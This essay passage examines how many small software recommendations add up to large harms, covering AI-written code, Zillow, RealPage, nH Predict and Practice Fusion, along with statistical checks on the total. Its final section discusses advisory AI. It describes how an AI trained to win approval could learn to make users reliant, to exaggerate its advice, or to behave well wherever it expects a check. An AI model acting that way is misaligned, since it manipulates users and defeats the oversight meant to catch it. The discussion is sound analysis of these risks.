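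Human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The company filled the gap with automated reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey described the same strain. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of them and easier for 22%. Some 47% said they now reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to more often, while 19% said this happened less often. Only 9% of the people who received the survey answered it, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which draws on a survey of 239 practitioners, attributes the problem to AI making code easier to produce while reviewers' attention remains as scarce as before.

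Anthropic's code output has grown too fast for people to review all of it with the same care. If an engineer's daily output in 2024 took a colleague 20 minutes to review, 45 times as much would take 15 hours. An automated Claude reviewer therefore checks every proposed change. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, claude.ai. This is a real improvement because skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users.

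Automated review may be less effective when one company's model both writes and checks the code, because it can miss the same problems in both roles. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) raises this concern about review bots on GitHub. It also cites an analysis in which developers addressed 60% of comments from people but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from bots. A firm whose bots review 84% of pull requests may therefore get much less than 84% of the benefit of human review.

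Still, many developers find AI useful for reviewing. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. Those who used it did not find it easier than other developers did to keep up with the volume, though this may be because the busiest reviewers are the most likely to turn to AI.

### What passes when each change looks fine

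Duplicated logic is the simplest problem that can build up unnoticed. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that AI agents wrote more redundant code than people did, with separate pieces doing the same job in different ways. Yet reviewers reacted less negatively to the agents' pull requests than to people's.

Suppose an agent writes a new function for calculating sales tax in each of 40 changes instead of reusing one. All 40 functions are correct, so they pass the tests and a reviewer has little reason to object. Then the tax rules change, and a developer has to find and update every copy. If she has a 5% chance of overlooking any one of them, the chance that she misses at least one is

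1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

With a single shared function, it would be 5%. The shop would then charge some customers the wrong tax because of code that was correct when the reviewers approved it.

Reviewers do notice some duplicate code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 27% of developers said that at least half the time, they came across code that repeated existing functions. While 39% thought this had become more common since AI-written code arrived, 26% thought it had become less common, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

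AI models tend to imitate the code around them, which is usually what a firm wants, but this can make a repeated insecure pattern harder to see. Suppose an old part of an online shop's program lets any logged-in customer open any invoice by typing its number, because the original programmer forgot to add a check for who owns it. If an agent copies this pattern into 30 new pages, a reviewer who compares the new code with the old will find it consistent. A property manager has a similar problem when checking a rent against those of neighbours who use the same software.

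Automated checks catch only some of these flaws. A security scanner searches code for known dangerous constructions, such as a password written into the program, but it may miss code that shows an invoice to the wrong person. Tests reliably catch crashes and wrong results, but only in the cases somebody thought to include. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix to an email program that solved the reported problem but would have disrupted how people view their mail about 99% of the time. The team realised this only after merging the fix.

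Tests are even weaker if the agent that wrote the code also wrote them. If it misunderstood the request and applied a discount after tax instead of before, it may write a test that expects the same wrong total. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites research that found the tests in agents' initial pull requests were often insufficient and needed later additions.

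Firms may also end up with fewer people who understand how the whole program fits together, even if somebody understood each change when it went in. The evidence is mixed. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% of developers said reviews felt less like opportunities to mentor authors, and 19% disagreed. Fewer, 43%, said reviews had become less useful for keeping up their own understanding of the code, and 38% disagreed. An employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

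### Failures per change and failures in total

Google's research programme DORA has surveyed software professionals about AI and the stability of their releases, meaning how rarely releases fail or need urgent repairs. In 2024 it found that teams using more AI delivered less software and had less stable releases. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) pointed out that in 2025 teams using more AI delivered more software but still had less stable releases. Google (2025) ran the 2025 survey in June and July and found that 95% of respondents relied on AI, more than 80% believed it had made them more productive, and about 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote.

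These are correlations between people's own reports. Heavy users of AI may work on newer products that fail more often anyway, and a team that releases more often has more chances to break something.

He and colleagues examined records of developers' work and found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly as AI use grew. But at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer was opening about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. This increase in failures matters to customers even though the failure rate fell, because an outage is just as annoying when the firm also made many successful changes that week.

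The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew even faster, to 2.6 times its earlier level. AI may have been helping developers clear old bugs, or developers may have been repairing new AI-written code, but the researchers could not tell which. Reverts and quick fixes also reveal little about duplicated or badly organised code, which may cause no trouble until someone needs to change it years later.

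Findings differ on whether AI-written code is less secure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used 37,623 pull requests to compare five commercial agents with a matched human baseline. The agents' code was less likely (odds ratio 0.63) to contain security smells, which are signs of a possible weakness, mainly because it had fewer passwords written into the program and fewer commands that run arbitrary text as code. If 10% of human changes contained a smell, about 6.5% of the agents' changes would. But if a firm replaced 100 human changes with 3.1 times as many agent changes, the number containing a smell would rise from 10 to about 20.

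*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* cites several studies that found more vulnerabilities in AI-written code than in human-written code, and one that found 63% more code smells, or signs of poor design. These results don't necessarily contradict Kraishan's, because an agent can avoid exposed passwords and still organise a program badly. Kraishan's data also end in July 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then.

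Some problems with AI-written code appear only after it is merged. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked what happened to 302,600 sets of AI-written changes in 6,299 GitHub projects and concluded that AI coding assistants create hidden maintenance work. But in a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, developers who later had to extend code written with AI help found it no harder to maintain.

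### Small changes that add up to an improvement

Good recommendations accumulate too. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that together cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, though no single fix would have made much difference. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, or a little over a working day per fix. Few firms would assign an engineer to such a task for that long.

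The gain in ordinary work is smaller but still large. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use raised the number of pull requests per developer by 46%. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not achieve this by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company was unusually well placed to benefit because it had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. In its older code, the gain from adopting AI was small and could have been due to chance.

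A firm can also limit AI-written changes to a pace that people can review. *Pomona* (2026) describes an AI tool at the financial data company Bloomberg that proposes small clean-ups, each meant to change about ten lines. One team aimed for one pull request a day and received 39 in 55 working days. Two-thirds corrected breaches of coding rules, and others added tests or removed unused code. The team gave up most of the speed that AI offers, but nobody had to approve hundreds of changes at once.

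### Amazon's outages in early 2026

The most detailed reports linking outages to AI coding tools concern Amazon, which disputes much of them. According to GeekWire, the *Financial Times* reported early in 2026 that Amazon's own AI tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. Amazon replied that the second outage had not happened. It said the first, in December 2025, affected one service in one of its 39 regions and resulted from staff setting access permissions wrongly, which could happen with any tool. It nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

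More serious failures followed at Amazon's online shop, where customers saw wrong delivery times on 2 March and Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders. In an internal review, Amazon named its AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors, according to a summary of *Business Insider*'s reporting, *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*. The *Financial Times* reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that the shop also went down for nearly six hours that month, which Amazon blamed on a faulty software release.

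An Amazon briefing note for a meeting on 10 March described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors (Ars Technica, 2026, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*). Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw two versions of the note (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

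Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company's account and the internal review may both be accurate, because a tool can contribute to an outage by giving bad advice without writing any code.

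The *Financial Times* reported that, in response, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing such a rule. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers had to document changes to 335 critical systems and get two reviews before release. A second reviewer might have caught the wrong delivery times. But requiring two reviews adds to reviewers' workload, and the second reviewer sees the same few lines as the first.

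No public evidence shows that any of these outages came from many small AI-written changes that each passed review. The reports describe sudden failures that spread widely, unlike Zillow's losses, which built up over thousands of purchases. Other causes are possible. For example, Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, which may have left fewer people to check changes or repair faults.

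## What the cases share and what a review of the total would have shown

In the table below, "unknown" means that no reliable figure is public. Several other entries are allegations or rough estimates.

| Case | Number of recommendations | Acceptance | Push in each decision | Total | Who bore it | Who could see the total | Did anyone notice at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Unknown; Zillow bought 23,935 homes | Unknown; most owners refused | Overlay of 4%, later 7–8% | $304 million write-down, with $240–265 million more expected | Zillow and its investors | Zillow's managers | Yes, pricing analysts |
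| RealPage | Unknown; the software priced about 4.2 million flats | 40–50% of new rents within 1%, over 85% within 5% | About $25 a month (1.4%) | Roughly $1.26 billion a year | Tenants | No single landlord | Some bad recommendations, but apparently not the overall effect |
| nH Predict | Unknown | Unknown; the 2023 target was to stay within 1% of predicted days | Unknown | Unknown | Patients and families | naviHealth and UnitedHealthcare | Yes, staff and patients |
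| Practice Fusion's pain alerts | Over 230 million | Unknown rate; over 700,000 care plans | One extra prescription per 4,600 alerts, if the total was 50,000 | Tens of thousands of extra prescriptions | Patients | Practice Fusion and Purdue | Yes, a physician and a lawyer at Purdue |
| Zara's markdowns, 2010 | Unknown | 46–61% at exactly the recommended price | Unknown; overrides were mostly too low | Unknown | Zara | Zara's head office | Yes, head office |
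| Nine hotels | Almost 6 million daily prices | 84% of price changes matched exactly | Changes overstated by about 20% | Unknown | The hotels | The software company | Unknown |
| AI-written code at one company | Most of 196,212 pull requests by the end | Unknown | Unknown | 1.4 times as many reverts per developer | The company and its users | The company | Unknown |

The number of care plans comes from Laine and Doctor (2020). At least a fifth of the plans, or 140,000, involved opioids, though many of those patients would have received an opioid anyway. The law firm Bricker Graydon's summary, *EHR vendor Practice Fusion agrees to $145 million settlement*, attributes the estimate of extra prescriptions to Practice Fusion's own analysis. If that is right, the company had calculated the total itself.

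### Where the push came from

Zillow's managers added the overlay on purpose, so they could have estimated its cost with one multiplication before any home was resold. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 at about $400,000 each, so an overlay of 7–8% comes to $270–310 million. The managers were betting that rising prices would cover this amount.

naviHealth's managers also chose their target for nursing-home stays, and Purdue, an outside company, paid for the pain alerts and helped design them. A firm can find deliberate pushes like these cheaply by listing every setting, target and sponsored message that moves many decisions the same way.

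Such a list would miss a push that nobody chose. RealPage's software may have raised rents through its rules, through coordination or through a wrong estimate of how tenants respond to price. Zara's managers were following a habit that predated the software. An AI model that copies an insecure pattern into 30 pages is imitating the code it was given. A firm needs evidence about results to find errors like these.

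### Who lost and when anyone could know

Zillow lost money on its own mistake, so the loss appeared in its accounts. In the rent, nursing-home care and opioid cases, the companies gained while tenants or patients were harmed, so a reviewer would have had to measure what happened to those people instead of revenue.

Results also arrived at very different speeds. Zillow bought a home and learned what it was worth a few months later. A patient who goes home too early may be back in hospital within weeks, but Frances Walter waited more than a year for a judge to rule on her denial. Duplicated code can go years without causing harm. The result for rents never arrives, because nobody observes what a tenant would have paid without the software.

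Zillow and UnitedHealthcare could have found most of what they needed to review the total in their own records. A medical practice that used Practice Fusion could not, because it saw only its own prescriptions, and a landlord would have needed data on similar buildings that didn't use the software. Regulators often had less data than the companies did. The Senate investigation of Medicare Advantage insurers relied partly on "data not provided to regulators", according to Senator Blumenthal (2025), whose staff wrote its report.

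### A running sum of errors

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up deviations that would be unremarkable one at a time. The analyst chooses a target, such as an average overpayment of zero, and an allowable slack. SPC for Excel's *Keeping the Process on Target* explains that a result beyond the slack adds to the sum and a result within it subtracts from the sum, which never falls below zero. If x is the latest deviation, k the slack and S the sum, then

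new S = max(0, old S + x − k),

and the chart signals a problem when S exceeds a limit h.

Suppose a home buyer wants to detect a shared error of 4% and sets the slack at half that, 2%. It finds that it paid 6% too much for the first home it resells, 3% too little for the second, and 9%, 1% and 11% too much for the next three.

| Home | Overpayment | After subtracting the slack | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
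| 1 | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | −3% | −5% | 0% |
| 3 | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| 4 | 1% | −1% | 6% |
| 5 | 11% | 9% | 15% |

If there is no shared error, the slack keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. A shared error of 4% raises the sum by an average of two points per home. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 7%, a limit of 80 points detects that shared error after about 38 resales and gives a false alarm about once in 8,000. Halving the limit to 40 points shortens the wait to about 18 resales but raises the false alarm rate to about once in 280. SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM* describes the same trade-off between speed and false alarms.

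Zillow resold about 33 homes a day in the third quarter of 2021, so 38 resales took just over a day. The longer wait was for homes bought with the overlay to come back on the market. If enough of them had sold by early September, the chart would have given a signal about six weeks before Zillow stopped signing contracts. Zillow was buying about 750 homes a week and later wrote off about $31,000 on each home it held, so six weeks' warning might have saved roughly $140 million. An analyst would have needed only a few days to make the chart, because Zillow already recorded the prices.

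This estimate is somewhat generous. The homes with the smallest overpayments are likely to sell first, which would delay the signal. The analyst would also have to chart homes by when Zillow bought them, since most of the homes it sold that summer had been bought before the largest overlays.

A firm can detect errors sooner after a pricing change by starting the sum above zero. JMP's *One-Sided CUSUM Charts* describes this "head start", which makes the chart respond faster to a problem present from the outset and has little effect when there is none. If the home buyer starts the sum at 40 points with a limit of 80, it should detect a 4% error after about 20 resales.

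Analysts usually keep a second sum for deviations in the other direction. At Zillow, that sum would have signalled in the winter, when profits were far above target and offers were too low. Zillow noticed the low offers without a chart and then raised them too much. A chart can show that there is an error, but managers still have to decide how much to correct, using results that are months old.

The method also works on counts. The international standard for these charts covers both counts and measurements, according to iTeh Standards' *Control charts*. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, according to a document submitted to the North Dakota Legislature (2025) that cites the Senate report. At the company's 2022 volume of about 6,300 requests a week, a refusal rate of 8.7% means about 548 refusals a week, with a standard deviation of about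 22. A rise of one percentage point would add 63 refusals a week. A running sum of data the company already had would normally detect that rise in about three weeks.

The Senate report recommended targeted audits after sharp increases in denial rates, according to AJMC's *Insurers' AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny*. An insurer could avoid such an audit by tightening its criteria slowly. A running sum would be a better trigger because it suits gradual drift as well as small sudden shifts (JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*). With either trigger, a rise in denials might be due to a change in the patients or the requests, so it is only a reason to examine a sample of files.

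A CUSUM chart of nursing-home stays would have been useless at naviHealth. It would most naturally have tracked the actual stay minus the predicted one, and case managers risked their jobs if that difference moved far from zero. More pressure from the company would have made the chart look better. A CUSUM chart also fails for rents, because the analyst has no target to compare them with.

### Decisions made without the recommendation

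A firm can measure steering directly by withholding recommendations from a random share of cases, called a holdout, and comparing the averages of the two groups. If individual results have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the difference is

s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups.

Suppose Practice Fusion had switched off the pain alerts for a random 9,700 of its 97,000 healthcare providers. The 97,000 is real, but the other figures in this example are invented. Over the first five months, providers with the alerts write an average of 0.50 prescriptions for extended-release opioids and those without write 0.42, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The gap of 0.08 is almost five times its standard error of 0.017. Across the 87,300 providers with alerts, that gap amounts to about 7,000 extra prescriptions, a pace that would produce roughly 50,000 over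 the whole programme. An effect too small for any doctor to notice could therefore have been clear by December 2016.

A pilot would have been as informative and far less harmful. If Practice Fusion had turned the alerts on for only 9,700 providers and left them off for the other 87,300, the standard error would have been the same, and there would have been about 800 extra prescriptions. But Purdue's marketing staff would have welcomed either result, so the test protects patients only if someone with no stake in sales sees the numbers and can stop the programme.

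naviHealth could have learned much more from far fewer cases. Suppose it had hidden the predicted date from case managers for 100 random patients, suspended the target for them, and compared their stays with those of 100 others. With a standard deviation of six days, the standard error is 0.85 days. If the target had been cutting stays by an average of 2.4 days, the gap would be 2.8 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The insurer would have paid for about 240 extra days of care. It would need a larger group to find out whether the longer stays made patients better off, by counting returns to hospital, for example.

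At Zillow, a holdout could have separated the overlay's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the summer of 2021. According to the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, the company launched a new version of the Zestimate on 15 June, within weeks of the first large overlay, and later partly credited the new version for the rise in signed agreements. If Zillow had left the overlay off one offer in twenty, it could have seen within weeks how many signatures came from the extra money. Later resales would have shown how much of the loss came from the overlay, since homes in both groups went through the same slowdown in prices. Zillow would have lost some purchases it was keen to make, though it turned out that it would have been better off without many of them.

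The effect on rents is harder to measure because buildings affect their neighbours. If RealPage withheld recommendations from one building while the buildings around it kept using the software, the neighbours' higher rents would let that building charge more too, and the comparison would understate the effect. To avoid this, RealPage would have to switch the software off across whole metropolitan areas.

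Suppose it did so for a year in 25 of the 50 areas in Calder-Wang and Kim's data, and that yearly rent growth otherwise varies between areas with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The standard error is then

2√(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57 percentage points,

so an effect of 1.4% is only about 2.5 standard errors. Half the country's large rental markets would have to go without the software for a year to produce a moderately convincing answer. RealPage would lose fees, its clients might lose revenue, and neither has much reason to agree.

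Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure the combined effect of coordination and shared information. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model to try to separate the two.

### A limit on total change

RealPage's default auto-accept limits compared each rent with recent ones, so they would have allowed a 36% increase in four weeks. A cumulative limit compares each rent with a fixed starting point. For example, a landlord might review a $2,000 rent on 1 January and let the software change it by up to 10% in total before the next review on 1 April. Once the rent reached $2,200, the software could not raise it further until a person had reviewed the whole period.

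The landlord also needs an annual limit, because increases of 10% a quarter compound to 46% a year. One RealPage client reported raising rents by more than 25% in eleven months. At a steady pace, that is about 6% a quarter, too little to trigger the 10% limit. A limit of 15% a year would have stopped the increases after about seven months.

Checking the total is useful because it doesn't require results. Zillow's overlays reportedly rose from about 4% to 7–8% between late May and July. If the company had required senior approval for any total above 4%, someone would have had to defend the second increase before any home bought under the first had been resold.

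Zillow could also have limited the number of homes it held to, say, one and a half times the previous quarter's sales. It sold 2,086 homes in the second quarter, so the limit would have been 3,129. It already held 3,142 at the end of June, so during the third quarter it could have bought only about as many homes as it sold. That would have meant about 6,600 fewer purchases and, at a write-down of $31,000 per home, about $200 million less to write off.

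The drawback of such a limit is that it restricts growth when the firm's bet is sound. Opendoor bought about 2.5 homes for each one it sold that quarter and avoided a comparable write-down. The same limit would have slowed its growth in 2021, although it might have reduced its losses when prices fell in 2022.

Software teams could schedule such reviews by the amount of new code. For example, a team might have someone read a whole part of the program after every 20 AI-written changes to it. That reader would find the first 20 copies of a sales-tax function before there were 40. This takes scarce time from an experienced developer, but probably less time than having a second person approve each change.

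Cumulative limits do not stop a bias that stays the same size. If a rent is 1.4% too high every month, the gap never grows toward a 10% limit. nH Predict made a new estimate for each patient, and each pain alert was a separate event, so neither the estimates nor the alerts built on earlier ones.

### The four-fifths rule for groups of decisions

US employment law has long included a way to judge many decisions together. An employer can usually give a plausible reason for rejecting any one applicant, so federal guidelines compare the share of each group's applicants who are selected. If the rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010).

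In an example from HR-Guide's *EEO*, 50% of white applicants and 30% of African-American applicants pass a test. The ratio of these pass rates is 60%, which is below the 80% threshold. Nobody has to show that a particular applicant should have passed. The employer can still defend the test by proving that it is necessary for the business, but an applicant may win by showing that the employer refused a less harmful alternative.

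*Title VII and AI* (2023), from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), discusses how these requirements may apply to AI tools for selecting staff. The EEOC, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, now plans to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, and other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. No final rule had appeared by early December.

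An insurer or regulator could use the ratio to compare approval rates over time, but would need to choose the threshold carefully. UnitedHealthcare approved 91.3% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 77.3% in 2022, a ratio of 85%, which passes. The ratio for nursing homes is about 89%, which also passes, even though refusals rose ninefold. When nearly all requests are approved at the start, refusals can multiply without lowering the approval rate much. For inpatient rehabilitation, approvals fell from 58.2% in 2020 to 28.6% in 2022, a ratio of 49%, which clearly fails. A regulator with figures for each type of care could have calculated this quickly, but Medicare's regulator received only combined totals.

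The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. If two groups of 20 applicants each have a true pass rate of 50%, chance alone will put the ratio below 80% about 46% of the time. And the ratio can't detect harm that falls on everyone equally, as when the software raises every tenant's rent by the same percentage.

### Whether reviews of single decisions would have caught the problem

The claim that no review of single decisions would have flagged the outcome is weakest for Zillow. Pricing analysts saw the overlay on individual homes, and people who reviewed unsold homes blamed it. One former analyst said he was told in weekly emails not to be "alarmed" when the additions changed his valuations, so the company apparently expected people to notice. A former employee also told Bloomberg that some owners were delighted that Zillow was paying them $50,000 more than their homes were worth.

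The analysts' complaints were partly a review of the total, however. They compared cases on Slack and were worried partly because the additions were becoming larger and more common. Zillow's managers reportedly dismissed these warnings, but in the spring they had responded quickly when their own totals showed too few purchases. A chart of resale losses might therefore have influenced them more than the analysts did. They might also have ignored it, since one former employee recalled Barton saying in July or August that Zillow might slow or stop buying to clear its backlog of renovations, and Zillow didn't pause buying until October.

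The claim is half right for the insurers. Walter's medical notes were enough to show that her denial was wrong, but no single file could show how many other patients were in her position. Reviewing a random sample of files, as the health department's inspector general did, would provide an estimate. If 13% of denials are wrong, a sample of 400 would estimate that percentage with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. At an hour per file, one reviewer would need about ten weeks.

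Practice Fusion's alerts would have passed almost any review of a single visit. The Los Angeles Times quoted a dermatologist who had used the software for five years and did not recall seeing such an alert. A specialist could have found the fault by comparing the menu with national guidelines. That would have been a review of the rule behind the recommendations rather than of single decisions or their total, and it was the only one of the three available before the first patient was affected.

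AI-written code does not yet offer a fair test, because nobody has shown that many acceptable changes have added up to a large failure.

Rents support the claim best. Landlords noticed recommendations that conflicted with local facts, such as an increase in a half-empty building. But an extra $25 a month conflicts with no such fact, and even a random sample of leases would not expose it. The inspector general's reviewers could compare each denial with Medicare's written rules, whereas there is no record of what a flat would rent for if landlords didn't use the same software.

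## What the cases mean for AI systems that only give advice

Most of the software in these cases officially gave advice and left the decision to people. Some researchers want to keep far more capable AI systems in the same role. They argue that if an AI only supplies information, a bad answer does no harm until a person acts on it, and the person can refuse each time.

### Tools, oracles and Scientist AI

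Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set off a long debate in 2012 about AI systems that only give advice. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, he describes an AI system as first calculating which action would best meet some aim, then either carrying it out or showing it to the user. He calls a system that carries out the action an agent and one that only shows it a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver can take another. Karnofsky argued that a very capable AI run as a tool would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent, and would have no reason to trick anyone.

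By this definition, RealPage's software is a tool when a manager reviews each recommended rent and becomes an agent when the landlord turns on the auto-accept setting. The software calculates rents the same way in both cases.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. According to a reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 15*, he thinks a system that carries out commands seems more dangerous than an oracle, but warns that this ranking isn't obvious. An oracle might be an agent that has goals but can act only by answering, and people can misuse an oracle even when it works as intended. naviHealth's target for nursing-home stays shows how such misuse could happen, since even an accurate forecast can harm patients if a company treats it as a limit.

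*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate how likely an answer is to be true, without pursuing goals. It could help researchers and check actions that other AI systems propose. In July 2026 the nonprofit LawZero announced a mathematical safety case for such a system in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*.

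Bengio and colleagues recognise that a prediction can change what it predicts, as when an election forecast influences voters. They propose having the system predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence.

In the earlier nursing-home example, patients needed 17 days on average, and ending coverage on the predicted day cut the average stay to 14.6. If the software learns only from those shortened stays, it next predicts 14.6 days, and the average stay falls to 13.2. Its predictions keep falling even though it has no goal of shortening stays. The software could instead forecast how long patients would stay if nobody had made a prediction, provided it could learn from patients whose coverage had not depended on one. That forecast would remain at 17 days, but the insurer could still stop paying on day 17.

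### Advice that people routinely follow

The main objection is that advice works much like action if people usually follow it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) turns this into a mathematical model. Oberman also co-wrote the Scientist AI proposal.

In the model, a person follows a share ε of an AI's advice and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each message can increase this share, which also fades with disuse:

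new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.10 and δ is 0.02, someone who starts out following none of the advice follows 60% of it after ten messages, and the share levels off at 83%. The person can refuse any single message, but that freedom doesn't limit how much they come to rely on the AI over time.

The RealPage case supports the objection. Accepting a recommendation took less effort than rejecting it, and auto-accept let landlords delegate the decision altogether. If Calder-Wang and Kim are right, rents rose by about 1.4%, though no landlord chose that overall increase.

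People still held most of the control in these cases, though often they were not the people who made the individual decisions. People chose Zillow's overlays, naviHealth's target and the opioid menu. Firms could also stop, as Zillow and Practice Fusion eventually did.

Arguments about advisory AI often conflate three questions that can have different answers for the same system: how much its outputs change what a firm does, whether it selects outputs for their cumulative effect, and whether anyone can notice and reverse that effect.

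### How much the outputs change what a firm does

Software can barely affect each decision and still have a large total effect, as Practice Fusion's alerts did if prosecutors' estimate is roughly right.

The freedom to refuse a recommendation can also change the outcome. Hotel managers left most new recommendations unused, and participants in Normann and colleagues' experiment who could override a price-raising algorithm charged less than those who had no algorithm.

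Oberman's model shows why weak influence is little comfort in a long relationship. Suppose each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the person and counts γ = 95% as much as the round before. Someone who keeps to their own best plan whenever they don't follow the advice can lose at most

ε/(1 − γ)² = 400ε.

The whole relationship is worth at most 1/(1 − γ) = 20, so this limit is informative only if the person follows less than 5% of the advice. The limit assumes the worst possible adviser, so actual losses may be much smaller.

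The model also has people either obey advice or act as though they had never heard it. It leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, as the hotel managers apparently did when they allowed for exaggeration. Using advice like this could protect attentive people, or give the adviser another way to influence them.

### Whether the system aims at the total

A commenter in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* imagined a future Google Maps that sends drivers along different routes to reduce traffic jams. It would still only display routes, but would choose each one partly for its effect on everyone else. If the software learned from feedback, it might find solutions that nobody wanted, such as sending drivers along dangerous roads because journeys that ended in accidents did not count against it.

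No public evidence shows that any program in these cases selected outputs for their cumulative effect. The evidence on RealPage's program comes closest, because the rents charged by landlords who use it fit a model in which those landlords maximise their joint profit. But a wrong estimate of how tenants respond to price could produce the same rents.

Software can also choose outputs for their effect on the user without aiming at any cumulative result. *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* contrasts a program that searches for a good plan with one that searches for words that will get the user to act. If Garcia and colleagues are right, the hotel software did a mild version of the second when it recommended €112 for a room whose best price was €110. Its designers presumably chose to exaggerate, but a system trained on results could learn to exaggerate without anyone choosing this.

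Oberman calculates when an AI trained to win approval would gain by making its user more reliant. In the simplest example, a message that builds reliance costs 0.1 units of approval now, because it is slightly less helpful. It then earns 0.01 units in each later round, because a reliant user rates answers more highly. Each round again counts 95% as much as the one before. In a conversation of 15 rounds, a reliance-building first message earns back

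0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097,

which is less than it cost. With a sixteenth round, it earns back 0.102 and is worth sending. A developer who tested this AI only in conversations of up to 15 rounds would never see it try to build reliance. Oberman has no data on real users, so the example shows that such a threshold can exist, not where it lies for any actual product.

Researchers disagree about whether a very capable AI could answer questions without goals. *Superintelligence 15* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that such an AI would need goals to decide what to learn and how to think. Pricing programs are too simple to settle the question.

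Which checks will work depends partly on whether a system selects its outputs for their total effect. A random sample of insurance files is informative partly because simple software treats the files that will be checked the same as the rest. A system that selected its outputs for their total effect might behave well wherever it expected a check.

Even a system without such an aim can benefit from its own influence. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that an oracle's questions become easier to answer if the world becomes simpler or more controlled. Similarly, ending coverage on the day nH Predict predicted can make the system look more accurate than it is.

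### Whether anyone can notice and reverse the effect

Staff at Zillow noticed problems but could not change the overlay, and staff at naviHealth noticed problems but could not change the target. At Purdue, a physician and a lawyer had doubts about the alerts, but the alerts kept running. Noticing a problem helps only if someone with both the authority and a reason to act learns about it.

Stopping was also easier than undoing the harm. Zillow still had to buy thousands more homes after it stopped signing contracts. Switching off the pain alerts could not help a patient who was already addicted. In Oberman's model, likewise, a firm could cap the share of advice that people follow or regularly wipe the AI's memory of them, but neither measure recovers what people have already lost.

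A firm may also lose the ability to manage without the software. Landlords set rents by hand for generations and could do so again. The company that He and colleagues studied would find it much harder to stop using AI, which now writes most of its code changes. Oberman gives the example of a driver who follows turn-by-turn directions for a year and can no longer find the way alone. A cap on advice or a memory wipe would not restore that skill.

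*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Auto-accept and unreviewed code are at most examples of passive loss, and in both cases a firm decided how much oversight to give up.

### Many small delegations across a society

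*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through many small delegations, without any AI seizing power. People influence economies and states by voting and choosing what to buy, but the paper argues that both serve people largely because they depend on human work, and would have less incentive to do so if AI did that work.

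Competition would speed this up. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that did not, and employers would stop training people for work they expected to automate. Losses in one area would also make it harder to resist in others, for example if companies used their profits from AI to influence laws and public opinion.

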